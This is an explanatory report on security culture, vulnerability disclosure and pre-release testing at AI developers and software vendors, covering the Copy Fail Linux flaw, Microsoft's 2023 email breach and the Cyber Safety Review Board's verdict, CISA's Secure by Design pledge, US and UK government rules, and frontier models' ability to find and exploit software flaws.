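# Security culture and pre-release testing at AI developers and software vendors

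## What is expected of AI developers and software vendors, and why it changed

Software vendors make the programs that other people run, such as operating systems, web servers and email software. AI developers train general-purpose models and let others use them. Their security concerns used to be fairly separate. By 2026 the most capable models, known as frontier models, could find flaws in other companies' code and write working attacks that exploit them, so a model release by one company became a security concern for others. Governments, customers and the companies themselves have responded with advice, promises, contract terms and some law.

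### One flaw, from discovery to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. In 2017 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, sped up some of its encryption code and introduced a logic error that went unnoticed for nine years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*, the error let any ordinary user write four bytes of their choosing into the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. Changing four bytes in the right program is enough to let that user become "root", the account that controls everything on the machine.

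An exploit is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. The exploit for this vulnerability, which its finders named Copy Fail, was a 732-byte Python script. SC Media reported that it worked on essentially every Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Debian or Ubuntu) shipped since 2017. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the attacker needs physical access to the machine, but this appears to be a mistake. Other accounts call the flaw "local", which in security means that the attacker already has an account on the machine, which could be a rented server in a distant data centre.

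Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found Copy Fail partly with the firm's own AI code scanner and reported it privately to the kernel's security team. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* gives the dates:

- On 23 March 2026 Lee reported the flaw. It was then a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone finds or attacks it.
- On 1 April the kernel developers committed a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. It undid the 2017 speed-up.
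- On 22 April the flaw received its CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Bodies called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these numbers and write the descriptions, as the CVE Program's *About CVE Records* explains.
- On 29 April Theori published the flaw, together with an exploit so that defenders could check their own machines.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed date. For the Copy Fail flaw, this went about as well as it usually does. Even so, on 1 May the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which looks after the security of US civilian government networks, added Copy Fail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA cited evidence that attackers were already using the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

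Attackers therefore needed at most two days from publication. The fix had existed for a month, but some major distributions had not yet shipped it when Tenable wrote, and a fix protects users only after their distribution packages it and an administrator installs it. The kernel's source code is public, so from 1 April anyone who studied the fix could in principle have worked out the flaw, even before it was published.

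AI affects both ends of that timeline. It helped a defender find a bug that human readers had missed for nine years, and the same kind of tool works for attackers. In April 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raised this concern with company leaders in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*. It pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, says can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. The NCSC wrote that other frontier models could also find flaws, but that making exploits with them was not automatic and their guardrails hindered it.

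### Three duties that share a word

"Security" at these companies covers three jobs.

Model testing means checking, before an AI model is released, what it could do to other people's systems and whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and an input that gets past them is a jailbreak. Product testing means looking for vulnerabilities in software before it ships, which any vendor should do whether or not it works with AI. Internal security means keeping intruders and disloyal staff away from the company's networks and its customers' data. At an AI developer, this includes protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

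The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary framework under the EU's AI Act, largely separates testing a model from securing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces its text. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety and security chapter commit to evaluating each model's risks and using the results to decide whether to go ahead with it. In a separate commitment, they promise to protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, against theft and unauthorised access. Models weaker than one that anybody can download are exempt from that protection, which is sensible because a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. None of the chapter's ten commitments covers flaws in ordinary software products.

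Doing one of these jobs well is poor evidence that a company does the others well. A developer could test its models carefully and keep their weights on a badly guarded server. A vendor could guard its own network perfectly and still ship Copy Fail. The jobs also protect different people, which affects who will push for them. A company has its own reasons to keep intruders out, and customers can demand tested products, at least if they are large enough. But the people whom model testing protects often run some other company's software, so they have no contract with the developer and can't pressure it by withholding a purchase.

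AI tools make the vocabulary even less clear. The New Zealand centre advised programmers to search their code with frontier models before each update, including the open-source components they use. This tests a product with a model, and it reveals little about whether the model itself is safe to release.

### Security culture, by its visible signs

Security culture is the habits, incentives and authority that determine whether a company puts security first when it conflicts with speed or cost. All companies say theirs is good, so the useful evidence is in specific arrangements and records.

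Under the EU Code, as the Georgetown research centre CSET summarises it, a developer should release a model only when all its "systemic" risks (the Code's word for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models) are at acceptable levels. Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable". The Code also separates roles. The executives who run research or products own the risks those activities create. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors the management of those risks. A committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees both. The design is good, but the monitoring role as described carries no veto, which leaves that executive in a much weaker position than one who could halt a launch.

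Signatories must also set incentives, including pay, that discourage excessive risk-taking. They must give risk staff enough independence to make an unbiased assessment, and provide them with people, money, information and computing power. Thorough model tests use the same scarce chips as training and serving customers, so a safety team without its own allocation has to ask for computing time from the people whose launch it may delay.

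How fast a company fixes known flaws is the easiest sign for outsiders to measure, and the record is poor. According to Verizon's annual breach report, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's exploited list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. A full fix is a demanding standard, since missing one server presumably means falling short of it, but 43 days is still much longer than Copy Fail's two.

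CISA tried to close it for the US government's own machines with a directive that CISA (2026) announced on 10 June. It ranks flaws by four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Is the flaw on the exploited list?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How much control of the system does a successful attack give?

A flaw that meets at least three of the criteria has a three-day deadline, whereas federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Copy Fail clearly meets two, because CISA has listed it and it gives an attacker full control of the machine. A short script can exploit it, but whether that makes it "automatable" is arguable, since the attacker must first get an account. Its conventional severity score was 7.8 out of 10, which does not account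 for an exploit already being in circulation.

In exchange for the three-day rule, agencies can leave most flaws for later. At one agency that CISA analysed, about 1% of flaws fell under the rule and some 60% could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, welcomed the clarity but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. The directive gave them 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to do so.

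The hardest sign for outsiders to judge is whether bad news reaches the board. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities. An unused channel may mean that there are no problems or that staff are afraid to report them. The New Zealand centre gave leaders questions to put to their security teams, such as whether their patching would cope if they had to do it more often and what their last emergency exercise revealed. A board that has never asked such questions will probably learn the answers through an attack. Companies run these surveys and meetings themselves, so the public mostly learns about them after something has gone wrong.

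### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance signed a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Two of the agencies are from the United States, and the others are from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The statement forecasts that frontier models will exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

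The agencies did not say exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted them as saying that the public would have broad access to the hacking abilities of the most restricted models within the year, whatever the developers did to prevent it. That goes a little beyond the agencies' own words, but it fits the pattern CyberScoop describes, in which freely available models have trailed the leading companies' models by six to eight months. The agencies cited no secret sources and gave no figures, so the only support for the forecast is their authority and that pattern.

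Most of the text concerns organisations that use software. Their leaders should understand their risks, give security chiefs authority and resources, and have confidence that defences will work in a real incident. Five practical actions follow:

1. Cut unnecessary connections and access.
2. Patch faster.
3. Deal with systems so old that nobody supports them any more.
4. Tighten control over who can log in to what.
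5. Rehearse for breaches, on the assumption that some will happen.

The agencies also want defenders to use AI themselves, to catch flaws earlier and respond faster.

Much less of the three-page document is addressed to software makers. It says that secure by design and secure by default "must become standard practice – not an aspiration". Secure by design means that the maker, rather than the customer, is responsible for making a product safe from attack, and secure by default means that a product arrives with its safe settings switched on. The closing paragraph calls on vendors, among others, to act now. Although the whole forecast is about frontier models, the document doesn't discuss testing them before release or make any specific request of the companies that build them.

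The agencies conceded that the actions "are not new", and Cybersecurity Dive noted that experts had recommended them for decades. Companies that ignored the advice for that long may not follow it just because it is repeated more sternly. The agencies respond that delay is now riskier, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. That is a good reason for careful companies to act sooner, but it probably won't change what careless companies do.

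### A scale of obligation

Demands on companies differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them. Seven kinds recur.

| Kind of obligation | How it works | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An agency or expert body recommends a practice | Nothing directly |
| Public pledge | The company promises something in public | Embarrassment, if anyone checks |
| Purchasing condition | A customer, often a government, buys only from companies that comply | It loses the sale |
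| Duty to disclose | The law requires it to publish plans or report incidents | Penalties for silence; the practices remain its own choice |
| Product requirement | The law sets a standard that a product must meet | It may not lawfully sell the product |
| Prior approval | An authority must agree before release | The release cannot lawfully go ahead |
| Liability after harm | A court can make the company pay for damage | It pays, but only afterwards |

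The order runs roughly from weak to strong, but liability is hard to place. It sets no requirements in advance, yet a large enough judgment could cost a company more than any fine.

The Five Eyes statement is advisory. CISA's directive binds only government agencies, but it affects private companies through government purchasing. The law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the companies that run systems for them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, made its own new vulnerability rules mandatory by 7 December to match the directive. Cloud companies must meet those rules to sell to federal agencies.

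California's SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to disclose information. It covers developers who have used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train a model. According to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, the law's provisions include incident reporting, transparency standards and whistleblower protection.

The EU Code is a voluntary pledge tied to a binding law, the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its safety and security chapter. Signatories use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, though adherence is not conclusive proof that they do. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cyberattack, or that someone has taken the model's weights, must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days. The limit is two days if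 the model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

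## Microsoft after the 2023 email breach: an official verdict on a company's security culture

Companies usually assess their own security culture. In 2024 an official US panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, called Microsoft's "inadequate" after a seven-month review of the 2023 email breach.

### How the attackers got into the mailboxes

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in some 500 related personal accounts. Analysts link the group to the Chinese government. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

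They did not need anyone's password. When a user signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that the user's browser presents each time it asks for data. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys, and its mail system trusts a token whose signature is valid. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so the group could write its own passes. Several safeguards should have stopped it:

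- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but difficulties in strengthening the consumer sign-in system delayed this.
- Staff replaced that system's keys by hand. After a large cloud outage in 2021, which Microsoft linked to the manual process, the company stopped replacing them at all. It had already automated the job in the separate system for business customers.
- No alert warned the responsible teams that an old key was still active.
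- A consumer key should never have opened business or government mailboxes. Microsoft had started to publish both systems' keys in one place, at customers' request, without adequately updating the code that told them apart.
- The mail system did not check tokens against a record of those that Microsoft had really issued, so it accepted forgeries.

The stolen key and the confusion between the two systems together opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

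A customer, the State Department, detected the intrusion through an alert its analysts had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to buyers of a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so it had no past records to check when it tried to find out what the attackers had done. Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen credentials and took ten days to trace the access to its own key. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, and when the Board finished its work in March 2024, the company still did not know which, if any, was right.

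### Why the Board blamed the culture

Eight of the Board's twelve members were federal officials and four came from outside government. The Board took evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, victims of the breach, investigators and Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. Participation was voluntary, and the Board said Microsoft cooperated fully.

The Board gave seven grounds for its finding, the first of which was a "cascade" of avoidable errors. The most telling of these was the decision to stop replacing keys. After the outage, Microsoft put reliability ahead of security. That might have been defensible for a few weeks, but the company then failed to prioritize the automation that would have removed the conflict between the two. A programmer can confuse two kinds of key by accident, but old keys stay in service for two years only if a series of managers put other work first.

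Microsoft's public statements about the breach also counted against it. On 6 September 2023 the company published what it presented as the results of its investigation. It said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of memory saved when a program fails, and that the attackers had probably reached it through an engineer's account they hijacked in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but called the errors "not material". When the Board asked about a correction, Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Until then, customers could reasonably think that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause of the breach.

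The Board also compared Microsoft with competitors that had faced similar attackers. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Google then rebuilt its sign-in system. It now replaces keys automatically and, where possible, checks each credential against a database of those it has issued. Amazon's cloud service signs each request in a way that authorises only that one action, so a thief can't use a stolen signature for anything else.

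Three further grounds concern missed intrusions and another breach. Microsoft relied on a customer to notice the theft. In 2021 it connected a laptop from a newly acquired company to its network without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised it. In January 2024 it disclosed a separate break-in by Russian intelligence that reached sensitive corporate email and, as it later emerged, source code. The seventh ground, the importance of Microsoft's products to the economy and national security, is a reason to hold the company to a high standard but not evidence that it fell below one.

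### Can one breach convict a whole company?

The Board conceded that any one of the failings "might be understandable" and based its conclusion on the pattern. That step calls for caution, because an inquiry that begins with a disaster looks where something went wrong and will always find mistakes. Comparing Microsoft with its rivals helps, but the rivals described their own practices and compete with Microsoft for customers, and the Board did not investigate any of them similarly. Each protection the Board recommended was in use at one or more major providers, but perhaps no provider used them all.

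Most of the technical evidence comes from one part of the company, the sign-in system. The blog Unmitigated Risk argued that security was uneven across Microsoft and that the Windows team appeared to be doing well relative to its peers. The Board's seven grounds for its verdict do not include a staff survey, which would show more directly how a company of more than 200,000 people makes everyday choices.

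Microsoft gave the Board narrower explanations than a failure of culture, citing unforeseen trouble in modernising an old system and an attacker with considerable skill. The FBI told the Board that the company's help was critical to understanding the attack. But Microsoft did not dispute the verdict, and a month after the Board's report it said in *Security above all else* (2024) that it was building the recommendations into its own plans.

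Other incidents support the Board's verdict. The Stack's *Microsoft vows dramatic software security overhaul* listed several from different parts of the business, including a misconfigured storage service that exposed 2.4 terabytes of customer information and a team of AI researchers that exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including passwords and secret keys. *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, on the security blog Shostack + Friends, called the findings a "well-earned rebuke" and said the Board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. The case is very strong against the managers of the sign-in system and those who left the false account of the breach uncorrected. It is plausible against the company as a whole, but there it relies on incidents the Board did not investigate.

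### What the Board asked for

The Board made 25 non-binding recommendations. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan and timeline for security reforms, and to hold leaders at every level accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft delay new features until security had substantially improved, so that feature work and security work would not compete for the same engineers.

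Most of the other recommendations address cloud providers in general. The Board said they should stop charging extra for basic security logs, replace keys often and automatically, and report suspected attacks by foreign states even where no law requires it. They should also publish CVE entries for flaws in their cloud services, even when customers don't need to do anything to fix them. The Board also recommended that CISA check every year which protections the major providers use, publish the answers, and name any company that refuses to reply.

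### The Secure Future Initiative as a mechanism

Microsoft had announced its reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. In May 2024 it expanded the programme and declared security its top priority, ahead of all other features. Chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to "do security" whenever they faced a trade-off between security and something else.

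Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had already told all employees in a 2002 memo to choose security over new features, but the Board concluded that the company had drifted away from that principle. The 2024 instruction differed in the arrangements that accompanied it.

Microsoft bases part of its senior leadership team's pay on progress against security plans and milestones, which gives executives a reason to care about work that brings in no new customers. This incentive is weaker because Microsoft sets the milestones itself. According to Computer Weekly, every employee must meet core security requirements as part of performance reviews. Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers for key security functions and engineering divisions, so that a named person is responsible for security close to where engineers write the code. The senior leadership team reviews progress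 weekly.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), an April progress report, also put the labour involved at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave much smaller hiring figures in June 2024: 1,600 more security engineers that fiscal year and 800 posts to follow, according to Gamestartup's *Microsoft in damage control mode, says it will prioritize security over AI* (2024). Most of the 34,000 must therefore represent time that existing employees took from other work, as a culture change would require.

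How much other work Microsoft set aside for the initiative is less clear. The company describes it as the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected that description because Microsoft had kept developing its core software, whereas it halted that work after the Gates memo. The article also noted that the programme coincided with a "mad rush" to add AI to everything, but granted that the company seemed sincere.

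### What the progress figures measure

The programme began with 28 objectives. In April 2025 Microsoft rated five as near completion and 11 as showing significant progress, CIO Dive reported. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three at their target, three near completion and 12 showing significant progress. The number showing at least significant progress thus rose from 16 to 18 in fifteen months. If the programme still has 28 objectives, ten have yet to make significant progress by Microsoft's own rating. Microsoft revises the work as threats change, so the two counts may not be exactly comparable.

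The individual figures are more impressive. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which accompanied the July report, includes these:

| Measure | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| User and device pairs with sign-in that resists phishing | 99.97% |
| Resources closed to public access | more than 732,000 |
| Unused applications removed | 1.4 million |
| Methods of detecting attacks added over the programme | more than 350 |
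| Full-time employees who completed mandatory security training | more than 99% |

These measures would make many attacks harder, but they only partly address the Board's complaints. Phishing-resistant sign-in would not have stopped Storm-0558, whose forged tokens bypassed sign-in. The new detection methods are more relevant, since Microsoft had failed to spot the forgeries. Training figures show only that people finished a course. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) comes closest to measuring culture. It put engineers' sentiment about security nine points higher than in February 2024, based on Microsoft's own survey. None of these figures shows how many product launches Microsoft delayed because of security problems, which would be the best evidence that it puts security ahead of competing goals.

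### Whether the culture changed

By September 2026 Microsoft's leaders were telling journalists that the programme was working (Geller 2026, *Accountability, oversight and AI*). Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board, had already credited the company with "significant effort" to clear away technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts and outdated code that make software hard to secure (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

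The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 point the other way. They hit versions of Microsoft's document-sharing software that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft had released fixes earlier that month, but they were incomplete. Attackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to China, got around them, and the company had to issue emergency updates. This was a failure of product testing, in an older product that gets less attention than Microsoft's cloud services. Most of the published progress figures cover Microsoft's own network and would not have revealed the problem. Still, a single bad fix is weaker evidence about culture than Microsoft's failure to replace keys for two years. The record number of flaws that Microsoft fixed in October 2026 could reflect either poor code or a better search for flaws.

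Microsoft's security leadership has also changed. In February 2026 Hayete Gallot became head of security, and Charlie Bell, who had led the initiative, moved to a role in engineering quality, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*. In July, NDTV's *Top Microsoft Executives Replaced In Major AI Overhaul* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that Gallot had replaced several of Bell's senior executives, cut hundreds of roles and prioritised AI-powered security products. Microsoft declined to comment. The new leaders may well keep the initiative going, but securing Microsoft is a different job from selling security tools and earns no revenue.

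### Who could reach such a verdict now

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security removed every member of its advisory committees, including those on the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department's memo referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In May 2025 four senators wrote to the department asking it to re-establish the Board, according to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), an announcement from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

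The Cyber Safety Review Board was easy to dismiss because it rested on an executive order. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) had raised this weakness a year earlier and argued that only a body insulated from markets and changes of government could do the board's work. Private investigators depend on present and future clients, and a breached company has its reputation, shareholders and lawsuits to consider. The crash-dump episode supports this argument, since Microsoft corrected its account only after an outside body kept asking.

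Two bills would create a successor. A September 2026 bill from Senator Ed Markey would set up an independent board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms. The board could compel witnesses to testify, and it would cover attacks by AI agents as well as near misses. AI developers now largely control the investigation of such incidents and set the terms on which outside groups may investigate, according to Johnson (2026) in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced in the House on 18 November, would put a board inside CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

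Neither proposed board could punish a company or assign legal liability. The old Board lacked those powers too, but its findings still carried weight. The power to compel testimony would matter most with a company less cooperative than Microsoft was. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

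## The Secure by Design pledge and government purchasing rules

In spring 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board judged one company after a breach. That same spring, CISA asked the whole software industry to make security promises before any breach, and the White House approved a form requiring government suppliers to vouch for how they write software. The form has since become optional, and the officials who ran the pledge have left CISA.

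### Seven goals and a year to show progress

CISA opened its pledge on 8 May 2024. It covers business software that customers run themselves or use as an online service, but not physical products. Companies that sign it promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year. The table summarises the goals from CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*.

| Goal | What signers work towards | Progress they could report |
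|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers using a second proof of identity besides a password | Share of users who have it, over time |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that arrive with the same password for every customer | Number of such products, over time |
| Classes of vulnerability | Fewer flaws of a whole type, such as memory-safety errors, which let a program misuse the computer's memory | Analysis of what caused the company's CVEs |
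| Security patches | More customers installing them | Share of users on each version |
| Disclosure policy | Permission for outsiders to test products and report flaws without legal threats | The published policy |
| CVE records | Prompt entries that give the type of error and the product affected | Entries with both fields complete |
| Evidence of intrusions | Logs that let customers investigate an attack | A policy on which logs the basic product includes |

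The last goal would have helped the Commerce Department after the 2023 Microsoft breach.

Each company decides how to meet each goal. It can act on all its products, or start with a few and publish a plan for the rest. For the goal of reducing classes of vulnerability, it need only choose one class. A blog post counts as documentation. CISA encourages, but does not require, a signer that has made no measurable progress to explain why. The only firm deliverable is the disclosure policy, because it is clear whether a signer published one within a year of signing. CISA says it "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

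The pledge's looseness was partly deliberate. In The Record's interview *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the effort at CISA, said the goals had to be ones that companies "felt comfortable committing to".

### What the signers did

Sixty-eight companies signed the pledge on its opening day, and 248 had signed six months later. By April 2025 the number was about 300, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). A version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* with 267 names includes Amazon Web Services, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, along with many firms that sell security products. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on that list, although both sell online services to businesses.

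Far fewer companies published updates than signed the pledge. At the six-month mark, when no report was yet due, Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" that were concrete. In mid-2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies. It omitted at least one, the security firm Sophos, which had updated its customers, according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge*. But even if CISA missed three companies for every one it listed, most signers would have reported nothing.

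Some of the reported changes were substantial. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, announced that it would block password-only sign-in by November 2025. Amazon Web Services widened its multi-factor authentication requirements, and Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment, began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates. Such measures protect customers who would not have changed the settings themselves.

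It is hard to tell how much of this the pledge caused. Snowflake had its own reason to act, because in 2024 criminals had used stolen passwords to steal data from customer accounts that lacked two-factor authentication. Microsoft, another of the ten, was responding to the Board's verdict. Cable claimed only that the pledge let companies make incremental improvements faster than before.

Cable said CISA would not necessarily remove signers who did nothing, because the public should be able to see who had failed to follow through, and a company's absence from the progress page would show this. But the page listed ten signers and more than 250 were missing, so absence can't have embarrassed anyone much. CISA also wanted a civil-society organisation to judge progress independently, so that the agency would not both run the pledge and assess it, and it planned tougher requirements for the second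 year.

### The pledge after CISA's staff losses

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the Secure by Design programme, took the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer in April 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Cable has also left. By February 2026 CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff. Rep. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said secure by design was one of the two areas with the biggest losses, and his staff called its personnel "decimated", according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*.

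CISA has not renounced the idea. Bridget Bean, its acting director at the time of the resignations, told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches would evolve but its commitment to the principles would remain. In a strategy from October 2026, CISA promises data-driven guidance on software security, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA is also hiring again. The White House said in November that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The announcement said the new staff were in "mission-critical roles", which may or may not include work on this programme.

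In August 2026 CISA published a review of the flaws attackers used in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. In its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 41.5% of entries come from "stubborn weaknesses", types of error that have appeared nearly every year since 2019 on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) observed that CISA did not address why years of voluntary pledges had underdelivered. The figure is evidence that vendors left to themselves keep making mistakes they know how to avoid. It is much weaker evidence against the pledge itself, which opened seven months into the period and could hardly have changed code that customers were already running.

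Lord and Zabierek have continued their work outside government, launching a nonprofit called the Software Safety Institute on 9 November 2026. It aims to measure software security and change the incentives behind it. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that the flaws AI is now finding belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago, so telling customers to patch faster makes them bear the burden of defects they did not create. Their plan to measure progress independently is close to what CISA wanted from a civil-society partner in 2024.

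### A form that suppliers had to sign

The attestation rule grew out of an executive order issued in May 2021, after Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds and used them to enter several federal agencies. In September 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use outside software only if its maker attested that it followed secure development practices. The White House approved a common form for this in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

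A supplier that signed the form stated that it did four things:

- It built its software in protected environments, with measures such as separate development systems, multi-factor sign-in and encryption of sensitive data.
- It made a good-faith effort to keep the sources of its code trustworthy.
- It kept records of where its own code and outside components came from.
- It used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities, had a policy for dealing with them before release, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders.

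Because of the SolarWinds attack, most of the form guards against someone tampering with a vendor's code. Only the final item concerns the vendor's own mistakes, which AI tools now find in large numbers.

The practices came from the Secure Software Development Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. Its four groups of practices cover preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. The framework describes the results vendors should achieve and lets them choose the tools. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for AI developers, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Its recommendations include protecting model weights from theft and alteration and checking training data for signs of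 tampering before using it. It covers how companies develop models but not how they run them afterwards. The federal form was already final by then, so suppliers never had to attest to the AI practices.

The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign. Anyone who wilfully gave false information risked prosecution under the federal law against false statements. A supplier that could not attest to everything had to list the gaps and submit a plan for closing them. A supplier could submit an independent assessment instead of its own attestation, but few rules in this area required anyone to check suppliers' claims. The system therefore relied on the signature, which probably had the most effect inside the company, where an executive facing personal liability had a reason to ask engineers whether the statement was true.

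On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026): the process was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security, it kept agencies from developing requirements that suited their own needs, and it ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Vought made each agency head responsible for deciding what assurance to demand. Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may include a right to request a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

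### Britain's voluntary Code

The UK government published its Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025. The government wrote the code with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and outside experts, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also endorsed it. Its 14 principles cover secure design, the systems vendors use to build software, maintenance, and communication with customers.

A vendor that follows the Code names a "Senior Responsible Owner" to oversee compliance, whose duties include telling customers about incidents that could seriously affect them and giving at least a year's notice before support for a product ends, according to SCL's *UK government issues Software Security Code of Practice*. The notice matters because even diligent customers cannot keep a product patched once its vendor stops issuing fixes.

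Deloitte's *The proposed Code of Practice for software vendors* reported that almost 90 organisations and individuals replied to the government's consultation on a draft, and that a clear majority wanted independent verification of compliance. The first result was a self-assessment template that vendors can share with customers. Taylor Wessing's *UK government publishes Software Security Code of Practice for software vendors* (2025) reported that customers can also demand an independent audit and that the government was developing a certification scheme. By 2026, vendors could be evaluated at test facilities under the National Cyber Security Centre's scheme, according to ISACA's *Setting the Baseline for Secure Software*. ISACA, a professional association, supports the Code and is one of the "ambassadors" the government has enlisted to promote it.

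The Code remains voluntary, so a British vendor can ignore it unless a customer insists on it. Vendors can, however, get an outside check, which the American pledge never offered.

### How often companies test, and who can stop a release

Surveys give some idea of what vendors do when they aren't asked to sign a commitment. The companies that publish these surveys sell security testing, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

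Aikido Security, which sells automated testing tools, found that only 21% of organisations validate security on every release. Help Net Security's *Security testing was built for a slower world* also reports Aikido's findings that only a third of security teams have both the power to halt a release and responsibility for the outcome, and that just 40% of organisations promptly check that a fix worked. That step failed for Microsoft's SharePoint customers in 2025.

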